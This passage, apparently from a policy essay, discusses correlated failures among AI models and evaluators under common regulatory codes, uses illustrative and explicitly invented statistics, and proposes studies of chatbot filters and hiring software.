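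Systems built by separate firms can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 programs for the same task, then ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because programmers working alone had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

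Shared data can have the same effect. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, examine models that learn from a single set of examples. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 10,000, and several firms train diagnostic software on the same 10,000 medical records. The records have a 37% chance of including no patient with the disease, in which case every firm's software may miss it. Training more models on those records wouldn't help. The firms would need about 46,000 records to get that chance below 1%. If the failures instead come from random choices during training, retraining with different random choices can help.

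A diversity rule that only counts suppliers could therefore achieve little. Suppose the best evaluator misses 10% of a model's serious faults and the second-best misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 2% of the faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, because they use similar tests, 8% get past both, so the second evaluator adds little to the first. A rule that required the evaluators to use different data and methods would do more good.

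Variety also adds risk, as the Irregular incidents show. Each additional evaluator that tests dangerous abilities needs access to a model with reduced safeguards, and could leave a connection open. If each of two independent evaluators has a 5% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is almost 10%. Legislators would have to weigh this risk against the faults that a second evaluator finds. They could reduce the risk by having the second evaluator run only the less dangerous tests.

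### Comparing firms under a common code

Models seem to become more alike as they improve. Researchers therefore can't attribute the similarity to a common code unless mistakes and safeguard failures are converging faster among models from firms that follow the code than among models from other firms.

Suppose researchers try the same 2,000 attacks on several firms' models before and after a code takes effect. The table gives invented results for typical pairs of firms.

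| Pairs of firms | Each model fails, before → after | Correlation, before → after | Both fail, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both under the code | 10% → 5% | 0.30 → 0.45 | 3.7% → 2.4% |
| Neither under the code | 10% → 8% | 0.30 → 0.38 | 3.7% → 3.4% |

With these figures, the critics would be right that the code made failures more alike, since the correlation rose by 0.15 under the code and only 0.08 elsewhere. But joint failures also fell further under the code, so the public would be safer. Researchers therefore need to report both the correlation and the rate of joint failures. They should also compare models of similar accuracy, and include models from outside the code when they estimate how difficult each attack is. Without those outside models, they could mistake a weakness the code created for an attack that is hard for all models.

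The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows a rough comparison, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025 while Meta refused. But a convincing study would need more than one large firm outside the code. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up their planned standards body in 2027, their models might also become more alike without any new law, and a researcher could easily attribute the similarity to the wrong set of rules.

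A regulator could isolate the effect of requiring a particular method by running a trial with perhaps 60 small companies that build chatbots. Half, chosen at random, would have to install the same filter, while the rest would have to block the same share of dangerous requests by any method they liked. The critics' prediction would be wrong if failures overlapped no more among companies in the first group than among those in the second.

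Researchers will soon be able to run a larger study outside the laboratory, using hiring software. They could send the same CVs, some from clearly qualified applicants, through products sold inside and outside the EU, once before the EU's duties begin in December 2027 and again a year after they begin. If five products each rejected 20% of the qualified applicants independently, all five would reject only about three in 10,000. If the share of qualified applicants rejected by every product grows no faster in the EU than elsewhere, the common requirements haven't made those applicants more likely to be rejected everywhere.
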